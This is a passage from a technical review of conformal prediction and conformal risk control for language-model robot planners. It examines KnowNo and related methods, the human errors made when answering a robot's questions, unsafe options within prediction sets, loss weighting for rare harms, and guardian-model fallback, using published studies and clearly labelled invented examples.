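Participants in that trial could ignore the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had proposed requiring people to choose from it. Under that rule, lowering the error level makes the set less likely to omit the right answer, but also longer and harder to choose from.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people classify distorted photos more accurately when they must choose from a classifier's prediction set. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about photos from 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could select "Other" and give a different answer. The strict version produced higher accuracy across the range of competitive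 error levels. People alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier alone was right about 85% of the time.

When people may choose an answer outside the list, they can recover if the list lacks the right answer, but they can also reject a list that contains it. In the lenient version, which allows this choice, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they answered wrongly when it was on the list. Some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the comparison doesn't show how often people rejected a list that contained the right answer.

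On all but the easier photos, people were more accurate with smaller sets, provided the right answer was included. Demanding more coverage makes the sets larger, so it can raise the bound on failures. In an invented example, a robot calibrated at ε = 0.05 asks in 90% of tasks, and people get 10% of its long questions wrong. The bound is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. At ε = 0.08, the robot asks in 60% of tasks and people get 5% of its shorter questions wrong, so the bound is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11.

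Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best error level by testing different levels on people. To reduce the number of trials, they assume that someone who picks the right answer from one list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Each answer then provides information about several error levels.

The experiment supports short lists, but a robot still needs a way for the person to stop it. In a photo-labelling task, a forced wrong answer is no worse than a blank one, whereas a robot that halts will usually do less damage than one that carries out the wrong action.

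Limiting people's choices can also make them fail where they would have succeeded alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses conformal risk control to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit. It finds a trade-off between this limit and accuracy, using answers from two studies of people.

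### From experiments to robot users

Of these experiments, a firefighting game comes closest to operating a robot. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds in which each move affected how the fire spread. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the players it supported could choose only tiles that scored near the best. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. But the players chose every move themselves, and the sets of allowed tiles were not conformal, so they had no coverage guarantee.

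Saying that you want the plastic bowl should be easier than naming the emotion in a stranger's comment, so users probably make fewer errors about what they want than people made in these studies. The studies' error rates may be a better guide for questions of fact, such as which fruit is rotten or which movement will fit a block into a hole.

Other differences make the studies too optimistic a guide to how well a robot's user would answer. The participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial practised on 20 examples, earned more for accurate answers, and saw the right answer after each response. A robot's user may be busy cooking when the robot asks for help, and may discover a mistake only after the robot has acted.

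*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who decide for themselves and then check the prediction set from people who consider only the options in it. The second group is less likely to notice that the right action is missing and to halt the robot.

Hullman and colleagues also warn that people may think the coverage rate applies to the particular set in front of them. If the kitchen robot labeled the options in each question "85% likely to include the right action", the label could be wrong even on average. The 85% is the rate across all tasks, including those where the robot doesn't ask, and the rate for the tasks where it does ask could be as low as 78%.

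### Calibrating the robot and the person together

A robot's maker can measure human error and planner error together by testing the calibrated robot on 400 new scenarios, with real people answering its questions. If 43 or fewer end in failure, the maker can be 99% confident that the combined failure rate is below 15%. The experimenters have to know what each person wants, for example by assigning the goals. The result applies to users who resemble the participants and answer under similar conditions.

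*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) presents a theory for combining human and model predictions that assumes the person's predictions are calibrated. It also tests what happens when random errors or a systematic bias break this assumption. The theory's qualitative prediction held in 55 of 56 combinations of settings and measures. But the errors followed the same pattern in the calibration and test data, which would not be true of someone who is attentive during a one-hour test and distracted months later. The paper also offers no remedy for a miscalibrated person.

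### Repeated questions

A person who has to answer a question in two tasks out of three may stop reading the questions and accept the planner's first choice every time, because it is often right. In the kitchen, this habit would lower plan success to 62%, the same as for a robot that never asks, and the person would still be interrupted just as often.

Occasional inattention does less harm. If a person answers 10% of questions at random and the right option is always on the list, the random picks alone make 5% of all answers wrong when the list has two options and 7.5% when it has four.

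Asking twice could catch some mistakes. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. Exactly one is wrong 9.5% of the time, and the robot then has to ask again or stop because the answers disagree. However, someone who says "left" from the opposite side of the table will probably say "left" again. A second question would be more useful if it described the result, such as which block the bowl will end up next to.

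A planner could also weigh the burden of each question. Let p be the probability that its top option is wrong, and c the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of a failed task. Asking is worthwhile when

p − e > c

If a failure is as bad as asking ten questions and people get 5% of answers wrong, the robot should ask only when its own choice has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. KnowNo has no term for human error, and adding one would require a reliable estimate of that chance, which a language model's confidence scores may not provide.

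Some requests for help also demand more of the human than others. Yuan and colleagues treat answering a question in words as taking little effort and correcting the robot's movements as taking a lot.

### When the question leaves something out

The coverage guarantee applies to the prediction set, not to the question that the language model writes from it. Suppose the set includes both a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the question is "Should I put the bowl in the microwave?" Someone thinking of the plastic bowl says yes, and the robot may take this as approval for the metal one. "The blue bowl or the grey bowl?" covers both options but doesn't mention that the grey bowl is metal. In either case, the person can answer honestly and still approve an action they would have refused if they had understood it.

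The error rate e therefore depends on how the question is worded, so a maker who changes the prompt used to generate the questions has to measure e again. A safer question would list every option in the set and include the property that matters, which here is the material. A second language model could also try to reconstruct the set from the question, much as SCP-NL2TL translates formulas back into everyday language. This would catch an omitted bowl, but it would catch the missing word "metal" only if the option had included it.

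The person may also lack context that the robot has. Hullman and colleagues point out that people often have information the model lacks, which is why the robot asks someone which bowl they want. But a person answering by phone from another room may not know what the grey bowl is made of. The robot would have to include that fact or a photo with its question.

A well-worded question doesn't help if the cut-off has already removed the option the person needed to see. Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on the suitable option with the lowest score, so that the set has to contain every suitable option. This makes the robot less likely to settle on one reading of an ambiguous instruction without asking. It also makes the lists longer, and people choose less accurately from longer lists.

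## Does covering the right action keep harmful outcomes out?

Coverage concerns the action the person wants. Even when it holds, a robot can cause harm in several ways:

- The right action is missing from the set, and the robot does something dangerous instead.
- The set contains the right action and a dangerous one, and the person picks the dangerous one.
- The person wants something dangerous.
- The robot chooses the right action and carries it out badly.

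The coverage guarantee limits how often the first of these happens, but not how much damage it does. It does not limit the other three.

### Two planners with the same miss rate

Suppose two household planners each drop the right action in 5% of tasks. In every miss, one wrong option remains in the set, so the robot acts without asking. One planner's misses all put a cup in the wrong cupboard, which costs the owner $0.50 worth of time. The other's all put metal in a microwave, which does $150 of damage on average. With these invented costs, 1,000 tasks give:

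| Planner | Misses | Cost of a miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaces cups | 50 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Puts metal in the microwave | 50 | $150 | $7,500 |

The two planners have the same coverage, but the microwave planner does 300 times as much harm. For its expected harm to fall to $25, it could miss only one task in 6,000. With fewer than 5,999 calibration scenarios, a cut-off that strict could not exclude any option. The cup planner would do only $500 of harm even if it put every cup in the wrong place.

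A maker who knows only the coverage can still work out a crude limit. If no harm occurs when the right action is in the set, then

expected harm per task ≤ ε × cost of the worst outcome

With ε = 0.05 and a worst cost of $150, the limit on average cost is $7.50 per task. The microwave planner's average cost equals this limit, while the cup planner's is 1/300 of it.

### Unsafe options beside the right one

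On the safety-focused kitchen tasks, 7% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained a potentially unsafe option. Liang and colleagues also report an "unsafe rate", the share of tasks in which the planner is certain of an unsafe action and so would carry it out without asking. The table converts both rates to counts out of 200 test tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model and a target of 85% for the conformal methods:

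| Method | Sets with an unsafe option | Certain of an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 14 | 2 |
| Prompt Set | 7 | 5 |
| Prompt Set with step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 8 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 6 | 3 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 1 | 1 |

KnowNo produced the most sets containing an unsafe option, but 12 of the 14 also contained another option, so the robot asked for help. Prompt Set produced seven such sets and would have acted on the unsafe option in five. These counts are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but the same pattern was clearer with the older GPT-3.5. With that model, KnowNo would have acted on an unsafe option once and Prompt Set 11 times, though KnowNo also asked for help in 94% of the tasks.

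Asking for help prevents harm here only if the person rejects the unsafe option. How often they have to do so depends on the mix of tasks. When Liang and colleagues used only safety-critical scenarios, 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the direct version of introspective planning. KnowNo's sets contained the intended action in 83% of cases, so at least 47% of all its sets covered the intended action but also included an unsafe option. KnowNo asked for help in 78% of the scenarios, so more than half of its questions included an unsafe option.

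Even so, asking often probably prevented some harm. Prompt Set with step-by-step reasoning had an unsafe option in 54% of its sets but asked for help in only 30% of scenarios, so it would have carried out an unsafe action without asking in at least 24% of scenarios. KnowNo acted without asking in at most 22% of scenarios, including those where the action was safe.

Raising coverage from 85% to 95% lowers the cut-off for including an option, which can add unsafe options to a set but never removes them. The robot will usually do fewer dangerous things on its own, because more of its sets will contain more than one option and so prompt it to ask for help. But the person will have a larger number of dangerous options to turn down.

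### When the person asks for something dangerous

The safety-critical scenarios included instructions that were clear but unsafe, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". If the correct option is whatever the person intended, a prediction set containing only that action counts as a success, and the robot carries it out without asking for help. A model that understands instructions better will be more confident in these cases and less likely to ask.

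KnowNo only counts the options that pass the cut-off and has no separate step for warning the person. It may end up with two options both when the robot can't tell whether someone wants a Coke or a Sprite and when it can't tell whether a tray will melt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish between types of uncertainty either, and warn that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to behaviour that is not safe enough.

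### When the right action goes wrong

In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, the plan succeeded 87% of the time, but the task succeeded only 76% of the time because of faulty movements. These movements account for nearly half of all failures, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that such failures never happen.

If a robot's movements work about 86% of the time, a maker who wanted to promise that it completes 85% of tasks would need coverage of 0.85/0.86, or 98.8%. With 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01, the maker would have to set the threshold at the highest of the 400 scores, and the robot would probably ask for help almost every time. If the movements worked less than 85% of the time, the robot could not reach the 85% target however often it asked.

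The 86% also combines harmless failures, such as a gripper closing beside a can, with damaging ones, such as dropping a ceramic bowl. A learned policy moved the robot for most tasks, but for some of the hard ones, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, Ren and colleagues scripted the movements and assumed the objects' positions were known. The kitchen results are therefore weak evidence of how safely a learned policy would handle the bowls.

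### Sets of outcomes instead of actions

A developer could calibrate on the outcomes of actions instead of on what the person wanted. For a proposed action, a model lists possible outcomes, such as "the food heats up", "the bowl melts" and "the bowl sparks". Each calibration case records an action the robot carried out and its actual outcome. Conformal prediction then gives a set that contains the actual outcome with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the robot chooses its actions as it did during calibration.

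The robot acts only if every outcome in the set is tolerable. If it acts and something intolerable happens, that outcome must have been missing from the set, so

P(robot acts and the outcome is intolerable) ≤ P(true outcome is not in the set) ≤ ε

This limit also covers dangerous requests and clumsy movements, because the calibration data record what happened, whatever the person intended.

The limit is loose when harm is rare. If 1% of actions end badly, a predictor with 95% coverage can leave out every bad outcome, and a robot that always acts still satisfies the inequality. Calibrating separately on the cases that ended badly gives a more useful limit, under which the robot carries out at most a share ε of the actions that would end badly. For ε = 0.05, this requires at least 19 recorded cases of harm, which a robot maker would presumably want to collect in a simulator.

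### Choosing between several actions

The inequality assumes that the robot checks one action. Suppose instead that it checks five and carries out whichever has only tolerable outcomes in its set. In some kitchen, all five would cause harm, and each set has an independent 5% chance of leaving the harmful outcome out. The chance that at least one of the five looks safe is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The robot then picks that action because its set is wrong. Without independence, the union bound allows up to 25%, or K × ε for K actions.

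The simplest way to avoid this is to choose an action before checking its outcomes. The robot takes the planner's top-ranked action, checks only that action's outcomes, and asks a person if any is intolerable. The original limit of ε then holds, though the robot will sometimes ask when its second choice would have been fine.

Alternatively, the maker can calibrate each of the five sets at an error level of 1%, which makes them larger, or score each calibration scenario by its worst-predicted action, as KnowNo scores a task by its worst step. All five sets then contain their true outcomes at once with probability at least 1 − ε, and the robot can choose freely among the actions. But scoring by the worst-predicted action requires knowing how all five actions would have turned out in every calibration scenario, and a robot can't try the other four after one that can't be undone, such as melting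 a bowl.

### A robot that imagines the outcome

Yuan and colleagues' system, from February 2026, predicts and describes the results of ten proposed movements. A second vision-language model, the verifier, then gives each description a confidence score. To do this, it first lists what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scores the descriptions under each one.

Listing the possible meanings of a request first matters when all ten candidate movements are alike. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their dominant-hand side, and every movement puts it in the right-hand hole. If the model scores the descriptions of these movements directly, it gives them nearly all the confidence. If it lists the meanings first, the list includes the possibility that the person is left-handed, in which case "none of the above" is correct.

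Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 scenarios for 85% coverage and tested on 40, half of them with vague instructions. The three tasks were putting a cup in one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes, and placing a nut on a peg in simulation. With the new scoring, the sets reached the target coverage. When the verifier instead reasoned step by step before scoring, the robot often asked for clarification nearly every time.

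The table shows the results for the cup task. Forewarn is an earlier system that also predicts outcomes but does not calibrate the verifier. In the last row, the robot has also learned from human corrections of its movements.

| Method | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
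| Calibrated, with questions and corrections | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

For the vague instructions alone, success rose from 50% with Forewarn, the uncalibrated system, to 65% with calibrated questions and 80% after the corrections. Further training of the robot's movements therefore accounted for half of the 30-point gain.

The last row has the highest success rate, and its 34 out of 40 matches the 85% target. But it also has six failed actions, compared with three in the middle row. That difference could easily be chance, and in the simulated task the corrections cut failed actions from six to four. Still, a success rate doesn't distinguish between a robot that stops to ask for help and one that drops the cup, so it can improve while the robot becomes more dangerous.

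In the simulated task, the final version succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, well short of 85%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower results there and on the block task to the difficulty of simulating precise contact between objects. Their guarantee covers the verifier's choice among descriptions and assumes that the predicted outcomes come true and that the descriptions are correct and complete. Each movement gets one predicted outcome, so the prediction set doesn't account for simulator errors. If none of the ten movements would work and the simulator had an independent 5% chance of predicting success for each, it would predict success for at least one 40% of the time. A real simulator's errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

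The descriptions can also leave out the harm. Under the prompt for the cup task, a description is one sentence on where the cup ends up, and a cup standing upright in either bin is a success. In several instructions, the cup has water in it. A movement that spilled the water but left the cup upright in a bin would still get a favourable description.

### The case for planning around the worst outcome

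Choosing between several actions is easier when the uncertain fact does not depend on what the robot does. A grey bowl is made of the same material whichever action the robot takes, so the robot can use one set of possible materials to compare all its actions. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) work out how a risk-averse agent should use such a set in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. For each action, the agent finds the worst result that any material in the set could lead to, then takes the action whose worst result is best.

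Here are invented utilities for heating food in the grey bowl, where higher is better:

| Action | Ceramic | Thin plastic | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat at full power | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Heat at low power | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Move the food to a glass dish first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the set contains only ceramic, the robot heats at full power and expects a utility of at least 10. If the set also contains thin plastic, low power is best, with a worst result of 6. If metal is in the set too, the robot uses the glass dish and gets 5. Kiyani and colleagues call the worst result for the chosen action a utility certificate. The actual utility is at least as high as the certificate whenever the set contains the true material, which happens with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted error level. Comparing the three actions adds no error, because they all rely on the same set.

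Two results support this rule. First, if the agent knows only the set and its coverage, and α is below 0.5, no other rule does better in the worst case over all scenario distributions consistent with that coverage. Second, an agent that knows the full distribution and maximises the average certificate can do no better than apply the same rule to well-designed sets, so it loses nothing by summarising the distribution as a set. An agent that maximises expected utility needs calibrated probabilities instead.

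The best sets for this purpose are different from KnowNo's, because they depend on the utilities as well as the probabilities. Suppose the bowl is ceramic with probability 90%, thin plastic with 7% and metal with 3%:

| Coverage required in this scenario | Materials in the set | Action | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ceramic | Full power | 10 |
| 95% | Ceramic, thin plastic | Low power | 6 |
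| 98% | All three | Glass dish | 5 |

Coverage only has to reach 1 − α on average over all scenarios, so the method assigns less coverage to scenarios where doing so raises the certificate most. In each scenario, it leaves out the worst outcomes for the chosen action. Someone worried about metal in the microwave would have to set α low enough to keep that outcome in the set.

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, starts from a model's estimates and calibrates a single number. The guarantee holds however poor the estimates are, though poor estimates lower the utility it can guarantee. They report that in tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the algorithm achieved higher utility at each risk level than several earlier conformal methods.

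The guarantee requires exchangeable data and a known utility for every combination of action and outcome. The action also must not affect the uncertain fact, so the guarantee doesn't apply to questions such as whether the gripper will drop the bowl. The guarantee holds on average over scenarios, but the theory extends to separate guarantees for groups specified in advance.

The agent is also risk-averse only in a narrow sense. It maximises what finance calls value at risk, the level that its utility reaches with probability 1 − α, and ignores how far utility falls in the remaining cases. At α = 0.05, it would be indifferent between the planner that misplaces cups and the one that puts metal in the microwave, since both do the right thing in 95% of tasks. At α = 0.04, it would prefer the one that misplaces cups.

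## How does conformal risk control put harm into the guarantee?

Coverage counts every miss the same, whether the robot puts a cup in the wrong cupboard or a metal bowl in the microwave. Conformal risk control assigns each mistake a loss according to its severity and limits the average loss instead of the number of misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) as a generalisation of split conformal prediction.

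### The method

The maker chooses a setting λ that makes the robot more cautious as it rises, and a loss for each case at each setting. The loss must never exceed some maximum B, and it must never go up when λ does. With n calibration cases and a risk budget α, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the worst possible loss, which the method assumes for the new case because its actual loss is not yet known. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α. As with marginal coverage, this is an average over new cases and over draws of the calibration set. The guarantee also requires that the most cautious setting keep the loss within α in every case. For a household robot, that setting could be to ask a reliable person every time.

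The proof uses λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is within the budget. Finding λ′ would require knowing the new case's losses.

1. The choice of λ′ treats all n + 1 cases alike. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average, which is at most α.
2. The real calibration uses B in place of the new case's loss, which is no larger than B. Any setting that passes the real test would therefore pass the imagined one too, so the chosen setting is at least as cautious as λ′.
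3. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

Ordinary coverage is the case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The condition then becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 19 scenarios and ε = 0.1, it allows one miss, which gives the same threshold as conformal prediction in the first example.

Other losses can take values between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels the software missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average loss, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits exceeded 10%. The guarantee allows this because it applies only to the average.

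### A loss for a household robot

Suppose a robot acts on its top option if the planner's confidence is at least λ, and otherwise asks a person, whose answer never leads it to do harm. The robot's maker assigns a loss of 1 to a misplaced cup, 20 to a broken dish, and 100 to metal in the microwave. Raising λ can only turn an action into a question, so the loss on each task either stays the same or drops to zero.

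Here are invented results for 400 calibration scenarios, with a budget of 0.5 points of harm per task:

| Confidence needed to act | Cups misplaced | Dishes broken | Metal in microwave | Total loss | (Total + 100) / 401 | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 42 | 6 | 2 | 362 | 1.15 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 185 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 76 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 0.31 | 55% |

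The method chooses 0.80. At 0.70, the plain average is 185/400, or 0.46, which is within the budget, but the correction adds one more microwave accident and raises the average to 0.71, which is over the budget.

Unlike KnowNo's labels, the labels for this loss require someone to judge how much harm the planner's top option would do in each scenario. If they judge only the plan, the loss doesn't count dishes the robot breaks through clumsiness.

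### How much data a rare harm needs

The correction remains even if the robot does no harm in any calibration case. The condition is then B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so the maker needs

n ≥ B/α − 1

For coverage, where B is 1, this gives the minimum of nine scenarios at ε = 0.1. In the example above, it gives 199. If the maker adds a catastrophe with a weight of 1,000, such as a house fire, they need at least 999 cases for a budget of 1 and 9,999 for a budget of 0.1. With fewer cases, no setting passes, and the robot asks every time. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same minimum for a rule that stops software agents, where B is 1.

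Each fire during calibration at the chosen setting adds another 1,000 points to the sum, so one fire raises the minimum to 1,999 cases for a budget of 1 and 19,999 for a budget of 0.1.

Measuring harm in different units doesn't help, because B and α scale by the same factor. Capping the weight of a fire at 100 cuts the minimum by a factor of ten, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. The true expected harm could be ten times the budget.

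The requirement is reasonable because a small sample gives little information about rare events. A budget of 1 allows one fire per 1,000 tasks, and a robot with exactly that fire rate has a 37% chance of getting through 999 tasks without a fire.

The maker needs fewer calibration cases if it knows which tasks can cause fires. Suppose only tasks with a hot stove can, and these make up 1% of all tasks. An expected fire loss of 100 points within that group then adds only 1 point to the overall average. To meet an overall budget of 1 point, the maker therefore needs 1,000/100 − 1, or nine, calibration cases, all from stove tasks. A random sample of 999 tasks would contain only about ten stove tasks, and the rest would provide no information about fires. This approach depends on the 1% figure being right and on other tasks never causing a fire.

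A large B also makes the guarantee more fragile when conditions change. If 1% of deployed tasks are of a new kind and each does 100 points of harm, they add 1 point to the average, which is twice the budget in the table. With a 0–1 loss, the same shift would add at most one percentage point to the miss rate.

### Choosing the weights

Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the choice of loss to the user, and that choice can matter as much as the planner. If the maker doubled the weight of a broken dish to 40, the corrected average at 0.80 would rise to 0.59. The robot would have to use 0.90 and ask in 55% of tasks instead of 35%. The maker can't determine the right weight from the calibration data. An owner who has to answer the questions may want a lower weight than a neighbour who would also suffer from a fire.

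A single average also lets small improvements offset a serious harm. Suppose an update to the planner eliminates all misplaced cups and broken dishes at the 0.70 setting, but not the microwave accident. The corrected average is then (100 + 100)/401, just under 0.5, so the method lowers the robot's setting from 0.80 to 0.70. This makes the robot less cautious even though its remaining mistake is the most harmful one on the list.

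To prevent this, the maker can set a separate limit for each kind of harm. For each limit, the method finds the least cautious setting that meets it, then uses the most cautious of these settings. All the limits then hold at once, with no need to divide an error budget among them, because extra caution raises none of the losses. Suppose the limits are 10% of tasks for misplaced cups, 1% for broken dishes and 0.25% for metal in the microwave. In the table, the first two allow a setting of 0.70, but the third requires 0.80, so the robot uses 0.80. Getting better at handling cups would no longer allow the robot more microwave accidents. A limit of 0.25% still needs at least 399 cases.

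### Limits on the worst cases

An average harm of 0.5 points per task can come from a misplaced cup in every second task or from metal in the microwave once in 200 tasks. A maker who cares more about the microwave might prefer to limit harm in the worst tasks, which form the tail of the distribution.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control a quantile of the loss, for example to keep harm at or below 1 point in 95% of tasks. The method gives a task a loss of 1 if its harm exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then calibrates as usual. But like Kiyani and colleagues' risk-averse agent, the method ignores how far the harm exceeds the limit. With 400 scenarios, up to 19 tasks may exceed the limit, and every row of the table passes, including the one with two microwave accidents.

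Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging the loss over the worst tasks, such as the worst 5%. In the calibration data, this average is 16.6 points at the 0.50 setting and 3.8 at 0.80. The ordinary method gives a crude limit on it, because the worst 5% of tasks can't do more harm than all tasks together. If the overall average is 0.5 points, the average over the worst 5% can't exceed 0.5/0.05, or 10 points.

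In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method could control this measure directly. They cite another approach that does so with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites later work that controls tail risks such as toxic output from language models.

### When caution does harm

The proof does not hold if a more cautious setting can cause more harm. For example, a robot carrying a pan of hot oil might stop halfway to ask where to put it, when a less cautious robot would have put the pan down safely.

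KnowNo's rule has this problem too. Suppose the planner gives a dangerous option a confidence of 0.50 and the next option 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.60, no option passes and the robot asks the person. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the dangerous option passes and the robot carries it out. With a cut-off of 0.20, both pass and the robot asks. The harm goes from 0 to 100 and back to 0 as the cut-off falls. If the robot instead acted on its top option whenever none passed, lowering the cut-off could only turn actions into questions. That would restore the condition as long as the person rejects dangerous options.

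Without this condition, calibration can pick a setting that did well only by chance. Suppose there are 5,000 settings, and each has an independent 50% chance of causing harm on any task. With ten calibration tasks and a budget of 0.1, a setting passes only if it caused no harm on any of the ten. Each setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so at least one almost certainly will. The method then picks a setting that causes harm on half of all new tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the budget.

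One remedy is to replace each task's loss at a given setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This adjusted loss never rises with caution, so the guarantee holds again. But if stopping with the hot oil gives a loss of 20 at the most cautious setting, and a tenth of tasks involve hot oil, the average adjusted loss is at least 2 at every setting, so none can meet a limit of 0.5. The maker would do better to have the robot ask before it lifts the pan.

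A milder version adjusts the average loss instead of the loss on each task. Suppose three settings, from least to most cautious, give losses of 0, 10 and 0 on one task and 10, 0 and 0 on another. Adjusting each task's losses gives averages of 10, 5 and 0, while adjusting the average gives 5, 5 and 0. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this avoids inflating the loss on every task, but that the guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

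*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bounds the expected loss using how much the calibration result depends on any single case. If leaving one case out changes the expected loss by at most β on average, the expected loss on a new case exceeds the budget α by at most β. If β is known, the maker can calibrate at α − β to stay within the budget.

How useful this is depends on the loss. For any loss between 0 and 1 that falls to zero at the most cautious setting, Angelopoulos gives a bound on the excess that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. With 400 cases and 101 settings, the bound is about 0.12. For the household robot, whose maximum loss is 100, that is 12 points on top of a budget of 0.5. With 10,000 cases, the bound would still be about 2.5 points. A second result gives an excess that shrinks much faster, in proportion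 to one over the number of cases, but it requires the loss to change smoothly with the setting, and the loss jumps for a robot that either acts or asks.

A third result concerns the share of unassisted actions that are wrong, which coverage limits only loosely. This share can rise with caution, because a stricter setting may turn more right actions than wrong ones into questions. Angelopoulos bounds the excess here by

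2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of confidence scores when one case is left out. K should be small if the planner's confidence separates right actions from wrong ones, and the maker can estimate it by resampling the calibration data. With α = 0.15, 400 cases and an average K of 2, the excess is 0.0085. The published bound adds this directly to α, but the definition of the loss requires dividing it first by the share of tasks in which the robot acts alone. At the kitchen robot's 33%, the limit on wrong unassisted actions would be about 18%, compared with 45% from coverage alone.

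Some designers choose a loss that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) have a language model translate an instruction for a vehicle into formal logic several times and group the translations by meaning. Their system then builds a controller that satisfies the k most frequent readings at once. A higher k is more cautious, but if the readings conflict, the system refuses to issue a controller. Once it refuses at some k, the rule treats every higher k as a refusal too. A refusal counts as zero loss, so raising k cannot increase the loss.

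This is plausible for a vehicle that hasn't started moving, but it wouldn't work for one that has to decide in traffic. As with SCP-NL2TL, the guarantee limits the share of all instructions that lead to a bad controller, not the share of issued controllers that are bad.

### Passing doubtful cases to a safer model

Overman and Bayati use conformal risk control to choose between a primary model that is cheap or especially helpful and a guardian that is more accurate or careful. The guardian can be another model or a person. The primary model scores every possible answer, and the system keeps those within λ of the top score. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian picks from the remaining answers.

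The loss compares two scores from the guardian:

loss = score of its best answer overall − score of its best answer among those kept

A larger λ keeps more answers, so the loss cannot rise. The method doesn't need token probabilities, because the primary model can write its scores as text. But the guarantee is relative to the guardian. The loss can be zero if the guardian approves of a harmful answer or if every available answer is harmful.

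In the first test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano answered questions about common misconceptions, and the larger GPT-4.1 served as guardian. The researchers calibrated on 400 four-option questions and tested on 284, over 30 random splits. A budget of 0.10 allowed accuracy to fall at most 10 percentage points below the guardian's. With that budget, the system got 76.6% right, compared with 55.9% for GPT-4.1 nano alone and 83.3% for the guardian. It sent 62% of questions to the guardian and cost about a third less than sending all of them. Choosing between the models at random, at the same cost, was 3.1 points less accurate. But with a budget of 0.25, random choice did slightly better than the system.

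The second test dealt with harm. It used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. People had rated the severity of each reply's safety violations from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness with instructions to ignore safety, and the guardian always chose the less severe reply, based on the human ratings. The loss in the table is the average severity above that of the safer reply:

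| Rule | Picked the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Guardian consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.68 | 0% |
| Budget 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.57 | 19% |
| Budget 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.25 | 72% |
| Budget 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

The average harm stayed within each budget. If the guardian were a person, a budget of 0.30 would mean consulting them on 72 of every 100 prompts, about as often as KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help. The primary model agreed with people about which reply was more helpful only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so the test is weak evidence of how much helpfulness a good primary model would lose.

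It is also not quite clear which loss the guarantee covers. Overman and Bayati describe a guardian score of 0 or 1, which would limit how often the system picks the more severe reply. The average severity could then be up to three times the budget. The results fit better with calibration on severity itself, since the average severities are all below their budgets. In that case, B should be 3, not the 1 in their formula, but with 500 calibration prompts this changes the corrected average by only 0.004.

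The guardian here had access to the human severity ratings. A deployed guardian would have to judge severity itself, and its errors would add harm that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Predicting what a person intends

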